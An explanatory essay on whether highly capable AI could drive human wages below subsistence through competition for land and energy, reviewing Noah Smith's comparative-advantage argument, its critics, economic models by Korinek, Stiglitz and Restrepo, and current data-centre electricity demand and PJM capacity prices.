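# Limiting AI's use of resources, or taxing its owners, to protect human living standards

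## Why a more capable AI need not impoverish people, and when it could

Artificial intelligence runs on chips in data centers, which need electricity, land and water, as people do. If AI becomes valuable enough, AI owners (the people and firms with a claim on the profits of AI models, chips or data centers) could outbid ordinary households for these resources. Many people might then be unable to live well, or even to survive. A government can protect people either by limiting how much energy or computing power AI may use, or by taxing AI owners and spending the money on everyone else.

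The economics writer Noah Smith briefly raised both limiting AI's use of resources and taxing its owners in one paragraph of his March 2024 essay, *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2024). The essay mainly responds to engineers and investors who expect AI to put most people out of work. Smith accepts their premise that AI may someday do every task better than any human, but argues that most people could still have well-paid jobs, perhaps much the same jobs they have now.

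### Comparative advantage

Smith's case rests on comparative advantage, an idea economists first used to explain trade between countries. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task when it gives up less than others would by doing that task, even if others do it better. What it gives up, called the opportunity cost, is the value of the best other use of the same time or equipment. Smith uses an old textbook example of a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary but hires one anyway, because the investor's time is worth far more when spent on deals.

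The scarce resource for AI is compute, the computing power supplied by the chips that run it. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, which Smith reposted in 2026, uses invented numbers in its central example to show how a human doctor could keep working despite producing a fifth as much value per hour as an AI. One unit of compute can produce $1,000 of value by acting as a doctor for an hour, while a human doctor produces $200. But the same unit of compute could produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer. If the human sees the patient and the AI does the engineering, the total is $2,200. If the AI sees the patient, the total is $1,000 plus whatever the doctor can produce in another job, which Smith assumes is much less than $200.

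The $200 has to be what is left after all the costs of using a human. In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, the blogger Steve Newman (2024) points out that most jobs use up something valuable besides the worker's time. A surgeon with a lower success rate leaves more patients worse off, and a delivery driver who crashes more often damages more vans. Explaining a task to a person may also take longer than having an AI do it. These costs can reduce the $200 to nothing, and then the human isn't worth employing, however high the AI's opportunity cost is.

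The example also works only if compute is scarce. If the supply were unlimited, the clinic could have a unit even after every engineering job had one. Smith's argument therefore depends on an AI-specific constraint, one that limits AI but not people. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* likewise treats time as the binding constraint for people and compute as the binding constraint for AI.

Technologists usually reply that compute will become extremely cheap. Smith argues that even then, the opportunity cost of using AI on minor tasks will keep climbing "without limit", because more AI makes society richer and a richer society wants more from AI. He suggests that in a society with an income of $10 million per person, nobody will hesitate to pay a human $2,000 for a doctor's appointment.

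That last step is too strong. The Yale economist Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, models an economy in which AI can do all valuable work, given enough compute. In the simplest version, total output ends up as

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the stock of compute, H is all human labor measured by the compute it would take to reproduce it, and A is the output from one more unit of compute. A worker whom five units of compute could replace earns 5A. So wages stay above zero, as Smith said they would. But A settles at a constant as compute piles up, and wages level off while the economy keeps growing. Nobody pays a human $2,000 for an appointment when an equally good AI appointment costs $1,500.

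The labor share, the part of national income paid for work, is then H/(Q + H), which falls toward zero. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 calculations per second for a human brain and as many as 10^54 for all computers in the very long run. Ten billion brains at 10^18 each would total 10^28. Smith does better in an extension of the model where AI also does scientific research, because rising productivity raises the value of labor along with everything else. Output still grows faster than wages.

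Nearly all income in such an economy goes to the owners of compute. Some of it is a normal return, the smallest profit that makes an investment worthwhile given its risk. The rest is rent, which is income above what was needed to bring a resource or an investment into use. If a data center must earn 10 percent a year to attract investors and it earns 40 percent, 10 points are normal return and 30 are rent. Smith also worries about this concentration of income, and doubts that doctors and hairdressers will be content with a 10 percent raise while a handful of people become "quadrillionaires".

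### When people and AI need the same thing

The human doctor's job is safe in Smith's example because nothing the doctor uses could go toward making more AI. Human brains use no compute, but people need food, heat and shelter, all of which take energy. Energy is therefore a shared resource, meaning a scarce one that both people and AI need.

Adding energy to the example changes the result. Suppose that chips are easy to make and energy is the only thing limiting AI. Suppose also that, for each hour the doctor works, the energy needed to keep the doctor fed, housed and warm could produce $300 of output in a data center. The doctor produces $200 an hour and can pay no more than that for the energy, so it goes to the data center. The doctor still has a comparative advantage in medicine but can't earn enough from it to live on.

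Smith accepts that AI could become so valuable that its owners bid up the price of energy until people cannot afford fuel, manufactured goods or even food. Comparative advantage does not guarantee people a subsistence income, meaning enough to buy the goods they need to live. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that "no iron law of economics" ensures that jobs will pay above any given level. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) explores how that could happen.

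Restrepo's model has the same weak point. In it, workers as a group cannot lose from AI, because they could always set up a zone without AI and produce as before, earning at least their old wages. The proof depends on compute and human skill being the only scarce things. If the economy also needs other finite resources, Restrepo writes, "the logic breaks down", since the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. He doubts that the damage would be large, because he expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy, and the total of wages and income from land and other scarce things to keep rising. He argues that people would be fine because "we own these other factors just as we own labor". That is true of humanity as a whole, but a tenant who owns no land would not receive the income from it.

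Smith thinks the real world is far from the case where energy is the only limit. His evidence is Rock's Law, a rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have not changed much over time, so something other than energy must be making compute expensive to build, and people have no use for whatever that is.

Newman was not convinced. In an email exchange with Smith, which he published as *Conversation with Noah Smith*, he argued that the world can still build more chip factories even as they get more expensive, or build more of the older kind. Smith agreed. Newman also asked why anyone who cared only about output would feed people when the same resources could build chip factories that would pay for themselves fairly quickly. Smith replied that he didn't know whether that would happen, and that it depended on the technology. A shortage of chips therefore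 protects people only while it lasts, and higher profits from AI give investors more reason to end it.

### The horses

Horses are the standard example of workers that comparative advantage did not protect. The economist Wassily Leontief was already using them in 1966 to warn of what machines might do to human labor.

*Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses a small calculation to show how a horse can have a comparative advantage and still not be worth keeping. A horse can plow 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles of freight. A tractor can plow 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. For each acre plowed, the horse gives up 5 ton-miles of hauling and the tractor gives up 10, so the horse has the comparative advantage in plowing. A farmer with three acres to plow would have the horse plow one, which frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles. If that hauling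 earns less than it costs to feed and keep the horse for a day, the farmer is better off without the horse.

Something like this happened to working horses in England, whose number peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and fell below 2 million by 1924. Clark (2006) notes in *A Farewell to Alms* that they could always have all stayed in work at a low enough wage, but that wage would not have covered their feed, let alone the cost of breeding replacements.

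Smith says horses disappeared mainly because urban land for stables and the human effort of looking after them became too valuable to spend on horses, even as calories got cheaper. American figures support him on effort. By 1944 farmers were spending about 760 million fewer hours a year caring for draft animals than around 1920, according to *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001). The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, yet horses kept disappearing. But Smith's account leaves out the countryside, where land mattered a great deal. A mature farm horse needed the crop from about three acres. American horses and mules ate the output of 93 million acres of cropland in 1915 but only 5 million by 1960, and farmers used the freed land to grow food and fiber for people.

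Demand for a kind of labour can grow for decades and still collapse, as it did for horses. Railways were expected to replace them, yet the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901, because rail freight had to be carted to and from the station. That changed only when an engine could replace horses at almost everything. In *You are not a horse*, the economist Brian Albrecht objects that the comparison with people depends on AI becoming that kind of perfect substitute, and that calling this inevitable assumes what needs to be shown. He is right that the comparison depends on this assumption, which Smith granted at the outset. Clark thinks that dexterity and social skill have kept even unskilled people worth hiring, and he warns that cheaper computing could erode both advantages.

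People also differ from horses in that they can own land and vote. They can hold claims on land and energy that do not depend on what their labor earns, and Smith's remedies rely on those claims.

### Two remedies and a political bet

Smith writes that if human lives were at stake, most governments would probably step in, either "by limiting AI's resource usage, or simply by taxing AI owners".

A legal limit on AI's resource use would create an AI-specific constraint that may not arise from technology alone. If data centers can use only so much energy, AI owners again have to choose among uses, leaving the less valuable jobs to people and the remaining energy for people to buy. In the emails Newman published, Smith calls this the "one simple super-regulation" that would keep AI from crowding people out. A tax would let AI use whatever resources its owners will pay for, but give people money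 to bid against them. Smith also floats a variant in which the government takes over all natural resources and pays the proceeds to the public, modeled on Alaska's oil-wealth fund, the Alaska Permanent Fund. He thinks that would be easier than taking AI itself into common ownership.

Under a limit on AI's use of resources, most people would still earn a living from work. Smith and Newman agreed that under a tax or a resource fund, people might not find jobs in the usual sense and would not need them. But people would then depend on the payments continuing. Taxing AI's owners also works only if those owners are people or firms that a government can tax. Smith assumes in his essay that humans own AI, though one of his worries is that AI might one day own itself.

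Both remedies depend on a prediction about politics. Smith says introductory economics classes commonly describe an outcome in which a few people own everything and everyone else dies, but "in reality, societies seem not to allow this". He can imagine AI owners with robot armies overthrowing governments, but thinks it unlikely. Newman noticed that the argument had begun as economics but now relied on the assumption that nobody would let people "starve in the streets". Smith offers no evidence for his prediction, and just before making it he mentions two cases that count against it. Farms take most of the Colorado River's water while nearby households sometimes run short, and cash crops are thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s.

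In 2024 Smith called it an open question whether governments would ever need to act. He is firmer in his introduction to the 2026 repost. He complains that most readers took the essay as a promise of good jobs forever, when he had said only that such jobs were possible if something limited AI and not people. He now says the economic danger is that AI will "gobble up all the land and energy", and he invites readers to treat the essay as a case for some legal restriction on data centers, though perhaps not the hard cap that Senator Bernie Sanders favors. But in *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*, also from 2026, he warns that outright bans would cut off the main source of American growth and hurt jobs and retirement savings, though he thinks limits make sense in the long run. He does not specify in the repost how much land or energy would be too much.

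## How competition for land and energy could push wages below subsistence

Wages are high in rich countries largely because labor is scarce. Since the Industrial Revolution, firms could keep adding machines and factories but could not manufacture workers, so each worker became more valuable. Living standards in advanced economies have grown about twentyfold since then, according to NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI*. AI that could replace workers would let firms build labor too. Wages would then depend on what is still scarce.

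### What one more machine does to wages

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, start with a very simple economy, whose total output is

Y = F(K, H + M)

where K is capital (factories and ordinary equipment), H is human labor and M is machine labor. Adding H and M together means that a machine can replace a person in any job. The two economists also assume that doubling every input doubles output, and that each input earns what one more unit of it would add to output. For labor, that amount is the wage, F_L. For capital it is F_K.

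Under these assumptions the payments to labor and capital add up to exactly the whole of output, a result known as Euler's theorem:

(H + M) × F_L + K × F_K = Y

Now add one small unit of machine labor. Output rises by F_L. The new machine earns F_L for its owner, but the pay of all the labor and capital already in use changes too. If F_LL is the change in the wage and F_KL is the change in the return on capital, then

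F_L + (H + M) × F_LL + K × F_KL = F_L

and cancelling F_L from both sides leaves

(H + M) × F_LL + K × F_KL = 0

The first term is negative because extra labor makes labor less scarce and lowers the wage. The second term must then be positive and the same size, so owners of capital gain exactly what existing labor loses.

Suppose 100 workers use 100 units of capital to produce $10,000 a day, and half of that goes to the workers, who get $50 each. (These invented numbers follow the formula Y = 100 × √(K × L), where L is all labor, human or machine.) If one machine joins them, output rises by about $50 a day, but the wage falls to $49.75. The machine's owner collects $49.75, the owners of capital gain about $25 without doing anything, and the workers together lose about $25.

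### Why capital can rescue wages and land can't

If firms add 100 machines instead of one, the wage drops to about $35. But capital now earns more, so investors have a reason to build more of it. Once they double it to 200 units, each worker has as much equipment as at the start and the wage returns to $50. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that if capital can grow in step with machine labor, workers need not become poorer in absolute terms. Their share of income still shrinks, in this example from a half to a quarter, and it approaches zero as machines multiply.

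Wages may take a long time to recover. The world's computing power doubles every few years, as Barnett points out, while doubling the American railroad network would be a huge undertaking. If AI labor grows that much faster than the things it works with, wages could fall far before the rest of the economy catches up.

Investors can't build more land. Suppose labor and capital each receive 40 percent of income and landowners receive 20 percent. If firms double both labor and capital, there is half as much land for each worker and machine, and wages fall by 13 percent. If they multiply both a thousandfold, wages fall by 75 percent and land rents rise about 250-fold. The same applies to any input the economy needs but can't produce more of. Korinek and Stiglitz find that such inputs eventually limit growth, that real wages fall, and that their owners collect all the rents.

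Competition for land can also hurt people whose wages hold up, because they need land to live on. In a city where the jobs are in the center, the newly rich can outbid workers for nearby homes, leaving the workers with longer commutes.

Korinek and Stiglitz see a way to make everyone better off. A government can tax land rents and use the money to compensate workers. This would not shrink the economy, because nobody produces land and so the tax cannot discourage its production. In the thousandfold example, a tax of about 0.6 percent on land rents would replace all of workers' lost wages. That sum would not cover the land they need themselves, which now costs 250 times as much, so a payment meant to protect living standards would have to rise with land prices.

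This works less well for energy. The amount of sunlight and uranium is fixed, but companies can build more power stations, and taxing everything a station earns would discourage them from doing so. The government would have to separate the rent from the normal return on investment. Korinek and Stiglitz also leave aside whether a government would choose to tax and redistribute on this scale, a question they call perhaps even more difficult than the economics.

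### How soon a fixed resource would matter

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, follow wages over time as AI takes over more and more tasks. People stay scarce, and well paid, while enough tasks remain that only they can do. Past a certain point the next task can go to a person or a machine equally well. Output is then

Y = A × (K + L)^α × T^(1−α)

where A is the level of technology, T is the fixed resource and α is a number below 1. Capital and labor have become interchangeable, so a worker earns only what a machine doing the same work would rent for. Every new machine lowers that amount, because T does not grow. Investors stop adding machines when the return only just covers wear and tear and their own impatience, and wages settle at that low level too.

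In one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, so some work is always left for people. Without a fixed resource, wages rise forever. When they add a fixed resource that receives 10 percent of income, wages peak after about 10 years, and labor loses its scarcity after about 25. The timing depends on the numbers they chose, but in their model any fixed resource eventually leads to the same result, however many tasks remain for people.

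Better technology pushes wages back up. In the thousandfold example, productivity would have to rise about fourfold to return wages to their starting level, a modest increase for an economy with a thousand times as much labor and capital. Korinek and Suh also model an economy in which AI automates research, and the gains raise wages. That model has no fixed resource. They expect that fixed resources would eventually limit both research and production, but they did not model automated research and a fixed resource together, so their paper can't settle which effect would be stronger or when.

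Barnett thinks technological progress could outweigh the downward pressure on wages for many years, even after AI can do every job. He is pessimistic about the long run because of physical limits. Productivity growth of just 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. At some point progress has to slow, and then scarce land and energy push wages down. He puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at roughly 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. These are personal guesses rather than outputs of a model, and the argument from physical limits supports the 100-year estimate much better than the 20-year one, since nobody expects to reach those limits by 2045.

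In the farming societies that the economist Thomas Malthus described in 1798, a growing population pushed wages down until people could barely feed themselves. Hunger then stopped the population from growing, which kept wages from falling further. Barnett argues that this limit disappears when machines can do the work. If wages fall below what a person needs to live but still cover the cost of running an AI, the supply of labor keeps growing.

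People would probably not end up working for wages below subsistence. Korinek and Stiglitz note that someone too poor to eat properly can't do a job well, so an employer gains little from hiring them. The result would therefore be unemployment, unless people had some other income.

Many people might have income besides wages. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people much better off even as wages collapse, because people also earn income from investments. They wrote the essay for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in this conclusion. It is consistent with the models above, but it does not cover people who own nothing and receive nothing from the government.

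### People and machines as two populations

In most economic models people consume and machines are tools. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, drops this distinction and treats the two as populations that live off the same economy. Each absorbs some of its output in order to survive and multiply, and each supplies labor in return. As he put it to the Darden School of Business, "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity." The basic equation is

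X_h + X_m = F(A_h × L_h, A_m × L_m, T)

The left side of the equation is what humans and machines absorb, and the right side is what they produce from human labor, machine labor and a fixed resource T, such as land or energy. A_h and A_m are the productivity of human and machine labor.

Korinek then asks which combinations of the two populations the economy can sustain. Machines compete with people for resources when they are not very productive, but can help support people when they are more productive. But the equation doesn't require any humans, and Korinek argues that an economy "of the machines by the machines for the machines" is possible. The machines would not need to be conscious or hostile, because a firm that spends all its profits on more data centers has the same effect on the price of land as an AI that buys the land for itself.

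Korinek and Stiglitz describe how the competition might unfold if AI systems act on their own behalf. At first, AI mostly needs things people have little use for, such as silicon, and people gain from cheaper products. Later, AI systems become numerous enough to drive up the price of land and energy. The human population could then shrink without anyone starving, because couples who can't afford enough space or schooling would have fewer children.

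One of three long-run policies Korinek lists for this situation is to pay everyone a subsistence income. Technology might reduce the amount needed, for instance by making food cheaper to produce, but the payment must also rise with the price of whatever stays scarce.

Another proposal is a "human reservation", which would set aside land and energy for people. People already own a good deal of both, and someone who lives on their own land doesn't suffer when its price rises. Korinek and Stiglitz worry that owners would sell, either because they are less patient than the AI or because the AI can earn more from the land and so offers a high price. They therefore suggest limiting people's right to sell to AI systems. Because energy gets used up, the reservation would have to give people a permanent right to a certain amount each year. This all assumes that the AI systems respect property law.

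The last option is to steer technology in a different direction or slow its arrival. Korinek and Suh model a slowdown in a scenario where AI could do all work within 20 years. A government that wanted wages to grow as fast as possible would leave automation alone for about 14 years and then hold it back, so that wages kept growing instead of collapsing. Little output would be lost at first, but eventually the economy would lose almost everything it could have produced.

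### An example with 1,000 kilowatt-hours

People can go short even when there is plenty of energy to keep them alive. A small hypothetical economy has ten people and 1,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of energy a day. Each person earns $100 a day and needs food, heat and other goods that take 20 kWh to produce. The example assumes that energy is the only cost of these goods.

Together, the ten people need 200 kWh a day, a fifth of the total. If energy costs $2 per kWh, each of them spends $40 a day on necessities and has $60 left. Then AI owners become able to earn a little over $10 from each kWh they use in a data center, so they will pay $10 per kWh for as much as they can get, and nobody will sell energy for less. Each person's necessities now cost $200 a day, so someone earning $100 a day can afford only half of them. The ten people buy 100 kWh between them, and the data centers use the other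 900.

People are in trouble at any price above $5. That is far more than households pay for electricity today, and real goods have other costs besides energy, some of which AI should bring down. The Joint Vienna Institute's *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), a set of lecture slides, notes that what matters is how prices change relative to each other. Things that take a lot of labor, such as haircuts and piano lessons, may become relatively cheap, while those that take a lot of energy, such as heating, become relatively expensive and perhaps hard to afford.

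The example assumes that data centers can use all the energy for sale. If the world has only enough chips to use 500 kWh a day, AI owners have no reason to buy more, and the remaining 500 kWh is more than twice what people need. The price of energy then falls back toward the cost of supplying it, so a shortage of chips would protect people completely in this case.

Korinek and Suh expect any shortage of compute to be temporary, though they say it may last a long time. Firms can build more chips and chip factories, but they can't make more of some of the minerals these require. Restrepo finds that while a shortage of compute holds back automation, total wages rise steadily, although workers whose tasks AI is taking over go through periods of falling pay. However, he assumes that land and energy are not scarce.

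Energy supply could also grow. Korinek and Stiglitz note that humanity uses well under 1 percent of the solar energy that reaches Earth, and that a very capable AI might remove one resource limit after another. If companies learned to supply unlimited energy at $3 per kWh, necessities would cost $60 a day, and a wage of $100 would cover them.

But the wage might not stay at $100. In Restrepo's model, a worker ends up earning what it would cost to do the same work with compute. If energy is the only cost of running AI, and an AI needs 10 kWh to do what a person does in a day, the person can't earn more for that day than the price of 10 kWh. The wage is $100 when energy is $10 per kWh, $30 when it is $3, and $200 when it is $20. At each of these prices, the wage buys only 10 of the 20 kWh the person needs.

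In this extreme case, neither cheaper energy nor higher wages would solve the problem. People can support themselves only if the AI needs at least as much energy to do their work as they need to stay alive, so every improvement in AI's efficiency makes it harder for them. If the AI later needs only 5 kWh to do a day's human work, people can afford a quarter of the energy they need.

Other costs of running AI change the result. Suppose replacing a worker takes 10 kWh of energy and $150 worth of chips a day. With energy at $10 per kWh, the AI costs $250 a day, so a person can charge $250 for the same work and buy 25 kWh with it. With energy at $3 per kWh, the AI costs $180 a day, which buys 60 kWh. Cheap energy therefore helps people a great deal as long as something else keeps AI expensive. But producing that energy may use up land, since solar farms need space and so do food crops.

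### Does comparative advantage protect wages?

As the previous section described, Noah Smith expects people to keep well-paid jobs because of comparative advantage. In his reply, *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, Steve Newman argues that economics alone would guarantee this only if AI couldn't make better use of any of the things people need for a comfortable life, including energy, living space and whatever goes into producing food. Newman also doubts that people could retrain fast enough if the jobs left to them kept changing. In the comments, one reader defended Smith but expected the law to reserve some energy and compute for people.

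By contrast, the economics blogger Maxwell Tabarrok argues in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* (2025) that human labor would keep its value. In *What About The Horses?* (2025), a follow-up written after readers asked about the fate of horses, he objects to the assumption, made by Barnett and by Korinek and Stiglitz, that machines and people are perfect substitutes. That would require AI to have the same advantage over people in every task. An AI that can do the work of 1,000 programmers but only two economists is not a perfect substitute, and people can specialize in economics. Even workers with and without college degrees are far from perfect substitutes for each other.

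Tabarrok adds that people, unlike horses, can use new technology, and that better tools and more capital should raise what they produce. Over the past few centuries, the number of people competing for work has grown enormously, but wages have risen anyway, mostly because technology and capital grew even faster. Barnett points instead to the thousands of years before the Industrial Revolution, when technology improved too slowly to make up for scarce farmland and most people stayed extremely poor. Both are right about the periods they describe, so we can't tell from the history which one AI will resemble.

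The most serious objection to Tabarrok comes from a commenter on *What About The Horses?*, who points out that a human body needs about 100 watts of power to stay alive. If an AI ran on 10 watts and was twice as good as the best economist and 1,000 times as good as the best programmer, it would not be a perfect substitute for people. But it could do one economist's work with 5 watts and one programmer's work with a hundredth of a watt. If energy were the only cost of AI, a person would earn far more as an economist than as a programmer, as Tabarrok says, but still only enough to buy a twentieth of the energy needed to live. People could earn enough to live only if there were some job in which AI used more energy than a person does. No AI with these abilities and this energy use exists today, and the 10-watt figure is only a supposition.

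Another commenter wrote that raising a human worker takes about 20 years and some $300,000, while starting another copy of an AI takes minutes. Comparative advantage is usually explained with a fixed number of workers on each side, which describes AI poorly once chips are plentiful.

Tabarrok's last argument holds up better against these objections. He argues that the humans who own the AI will spend some of their new wealth on things they want from other humans, such as handmade goods or being served by a waiter. The commenter who raised the 100 watts accepted that this would hold even if robots became better and more energy-efficient than people in every way. Korinek and Suh similarly find that wages can keep growing even when AI could do everything, if society reserves enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges. It is hard to know how many such jobs there would be, and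 they would depend on the tastes of AI owners and on the law, since the people doing them could not compete with AI on cost.

Tabarrok says his argument that wages will stay high is "not a mathematical deduction". He would worry if AI's intelligence stopped improving while robots caught up with people, because AI would then be closer to a perfect substitute for human workers without bringing much new technology. He would also worry if people spent most of their income on something only AI can make, such as status goods in a virtual world.

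An optimistic May 2026 Econlib article grants that comparative advantage "says nothing about how the benefits are distributed", and that wages would fall along with the price of compute. Its case for optimism is that compute can't keep getting cheaper as fast as it has recently. The cost of running a model as capable as GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024, but Econlib estimates that shrinking transistors to the width of an atom would make chips only about 140 times denser than today's.

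Firms could still make more chips even if transistors stopped shrinking, though. Econlib also predicts that AI's need for land and electricity will keep compute scarce. That might well keep AI too expensive for many jobs, but people also need land and electricity and would have to bid against data centers for both.

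## How much AI competes with people for electricity, chips, water and land now

In the previous section's example, data centers bought 90 percent of an economy's energy. Real data centers use nearly 2 percent of the world's electricity, and electricity is about a fifth of the energy people consume. But data centers' share of electricity is much higher in some places, and even a fairly small new buyer can raise prices sharply where supply is slow to grow.

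### Electricity

Data centers used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kWh) of electricity in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA). *Energy demand from AI*, also from the IEA, estimated 415 TWh for 2024, or 1.5 percent of world demand. The IEA projects about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3 percent of world demand. These figures include data centers that stream video or store company records, since few statistics separate out AI.

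Data centers used 17 percent more electricity in 2025 than the year before, while world electricity demand rose 3 percent, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. AI needs less and less power for each task, but more people are using it, and for more demanding tasks. Even so, data centers accounted for only about 8 percent of the growth in world demand that year. China accounted for 58 percent, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*, partly because Chinese households bought more appliances and electric cars.

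The United States has more data centers than any other country. Its data centers used 256 TWh in 2025, about 6 percent of the country's electricity, according to the International Data Center Authority, a think tank cited in E&E News' *Data centers’ global power consumption jumps 17%*. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* projected that their share would be 6.7 to 12 percent by 2028.

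In Ireland, data centers used 23 percent of metered electricity in 2025, compared with 28 percent for all homes, according to the country's Central Statistics Office. But Ireland's total consumption grew by 34 percent between 2015 and 2025, enough that data centers did not leave less electricity for other users in total. Those users together consumed about 3 percent more in 2025 than the whole country, data centers included, had used in 2015.

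Data center owners could pay far more for electricity than they do. At an assumed price of $100 per megawatt-hour, all the electricity that the world's data centers used in 2025 would cost about $49 billion. Five technology companies alone spent more than $400 billion on capital investments that year, and the IEA expects that sum to grow by another 75 percent in 2026. Doubling the price of power would hurt many households but do little to change these companies' plans. For now, a lack of chips and grid connections limits how much electricity they can use.

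### How a forecast becomes a household bill

The clearest case of data centers raising other people's bills is in the territory of PJM Interconnection, the largest American grid operator. It serves 67 million people in Washington, D.C., and all or parts of 13 states, including Virginia, New Jersey and Ohio.

PJM holds auctions for capacity, which is a promise to be available when demand peaks and is sold separately from electricity itself. PJM first forecasts the highest demand in a future year and adds a reserve large enough that a shortage should happen only about once in ten years. Owners of power stations then offer their capacity at a price, as do businesses willing to cut their own use. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first, and the last one it needs sets the price for all of them. The companies that sell electricity to homes must pay for this capacity, and they pass the cost on to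 their customers.

A small example with invented numbers shows why one new customer can matter so much. Suppose the existing customers need 95 megawatts (MW). The local power stations can supply 100 MW at $50 per MW a day, and any more costs $300. The existing customers pay $4,750 a day. Then a data center arrives that needs 10 MW. The grid now needs 105 MW, the price goes to $300, and the existing customers pay $28,500 a day for the same 95 MW. (PJM's actual auctions are less abrupt, because PJM buys somewhat less capacity when the price is high.)

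Capacity prices in PJM have moved almost as sharply. Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, attribute the jump to forecasts of data center demand and the difficulty of building new power stations. After the first jump, PJM and the state governors agreed on a temporary price cap. PJM simulates each auction without the cap, and OPIS's *PJM's 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Clears at Price Cap for Third Time* lists the results.

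| Year of supply | Price per MW-day | Simulated price without the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/2025 | $28.92 | no cap |
| 2025/2026 | $269.92 | no cap |
| 2026/2027 | $329.17 | $388.57 |
| 2027/2028 | $333.44 | $529.80 |
| 2028/2029 | $325.00 | $554.72 |

PJM (2026) announced the latest of these results on July 14. The auction cost $16.4 billion and still fell 6,831 MW short of PJM's reliability standard. PJM says the shortfall doesn't necessarily mean blackouts, but it will have to run the grid with thinner reserves. Customers will pay less than $16.4 billion, because some suppliers own power stations or have already signed contracts at other prices.

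Very little of the money goes to new power stations. Of the 138,318 MW that PJM bought, only 525 MW came from new plants and upgrades to old ones. Much of the rest of the money is probably economic rent, since many existing stations were already running when capacity cost a tenth as much. Lahvis and colleagues found that slow permits, scarce equipment and doubts about how many data centers will be built have held back the investment that high prices should encourage. So for the next few years, capacity in PJM behaves rather like the fixed resources in Korinek and Stiglitz's model, where extra demand mostly enriches their existing owners.

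Household bills rise by much less than capacity prices, because capacity is only one part of them. Capacity made up about 16 percent of PJM's wholesale costs in 2025, up from 6.5 percent in 2024 (Utility Dive, 2026), and wholesale costs are themselves only part of a bill. When the capacity price rose from $269.92 to $329.17, PJM (2025) expected some customers' bills to rise by 1.5 to 5 percent. The earlier, ninefold jump raised bills more. Average bills in New Jersey were 17 to 20 percent higher in 2025 than in 2024, and Lahvis and colleagues attribute part of this increase to capacity prices.

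Monitoring Analytics, the independent firm that monitors PJM's markets, estimates how much less each auction would have cost without data centers. Its president, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive that data centers accounted for $6.3 billion, or 38 percent, of the latest auction's $16.4 billion cost. He estimates that they accounted for $29.4 billion, or 46 percent, of the total cost of the last four auctions.

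Much of this pays for data centers that do not exist yet. In the auction before the latest one, the monitor attributed $6.5 billion to data centers, including $6.2 billion for ones not yet built, according to Utility Dive. PJM expects its summer peak to grow from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 183 in 2030 and 222 in 2036, largely because of data centers. If companies cancel some of these projects, customers will have paid for capacity that nobody needed.

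PJM plans to hold its next auction in December 2026. In August, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, which represents the state's utility customers, asked PJM to prevent excessive prices (*Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030*, 2026). It pointed out that PJM was introducing stricter checks on proposed data centers but usually doesn't finish its new forecast until February, after the auction. Howland (2026) reported in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* that by November other consumer advocates and the market monitor were asking for a delay. They warned that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily.

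### Why some studies find no harm to other customers

Data centers can also make electricity cheaper for everyone else. Much of a utility's spending goes on wires and power stations that cost about the same however many customers share them. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $100 million a year and sells a billion kWh, or 10 cents of fixed costs per kWh. If a data center then buys another 500 million kWh and needs $20 million a year of new equipment, the utility can spread $120 million over 1.5 billion kWh, or 8 cents per kWh.

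*Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies and found no evidence that other customers have subsidized data centers. The reviewers work for the consultancy E3, which produced some of the studies, and the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, paid for the review. One study found that Amazon's data centers in four utilities' territories paid an average of $3.4 million more per site than it cost to serve them. Another, for Virginia's legislature, looked for costs that utilities had shifted from data centers onto homes and small businesses and found none.

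Other studies in the review looked at rates directly. The consulting firm Bates White compared states and found that Texas and Virginia had the largest increases in electricity use, mostly because of data centers, and the smallest increases in rates. Rates rose most in California and New York, where use fell. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found much the same pattern, except in PJM. A working paper from Georgia Tech found a small average increase in rates in a subset of counties after their first data center arrived.

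The comparison between states is weak evidence that data centers keep rates down. Developers prefer places where power is cheap and plentiful, and high prices discourage everyone from using electricity. Spending on wildfire prevention, which is unrelated to demand, has also raised rates in some states. Beer and colleagues acknowledge that many of the studies show only correlation, and that most cover past years, when many grids had spare capacity.

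The studies of Amazon and Virginia are better evidence, but they only test whether data centers pay the costs of serving them. A data center can pay those costs and still raise other customers' bills. In the 95 MW example above, the data center pays $300 per MW like everyone else and receives no subsidy, yet the other customers' bill rises sixfold. Beer and colleagues describe this effect themselves when they compare electricity to housing, where prices rise for everyone when demand exceeds supply. They expect it often to last only until supply catches up.

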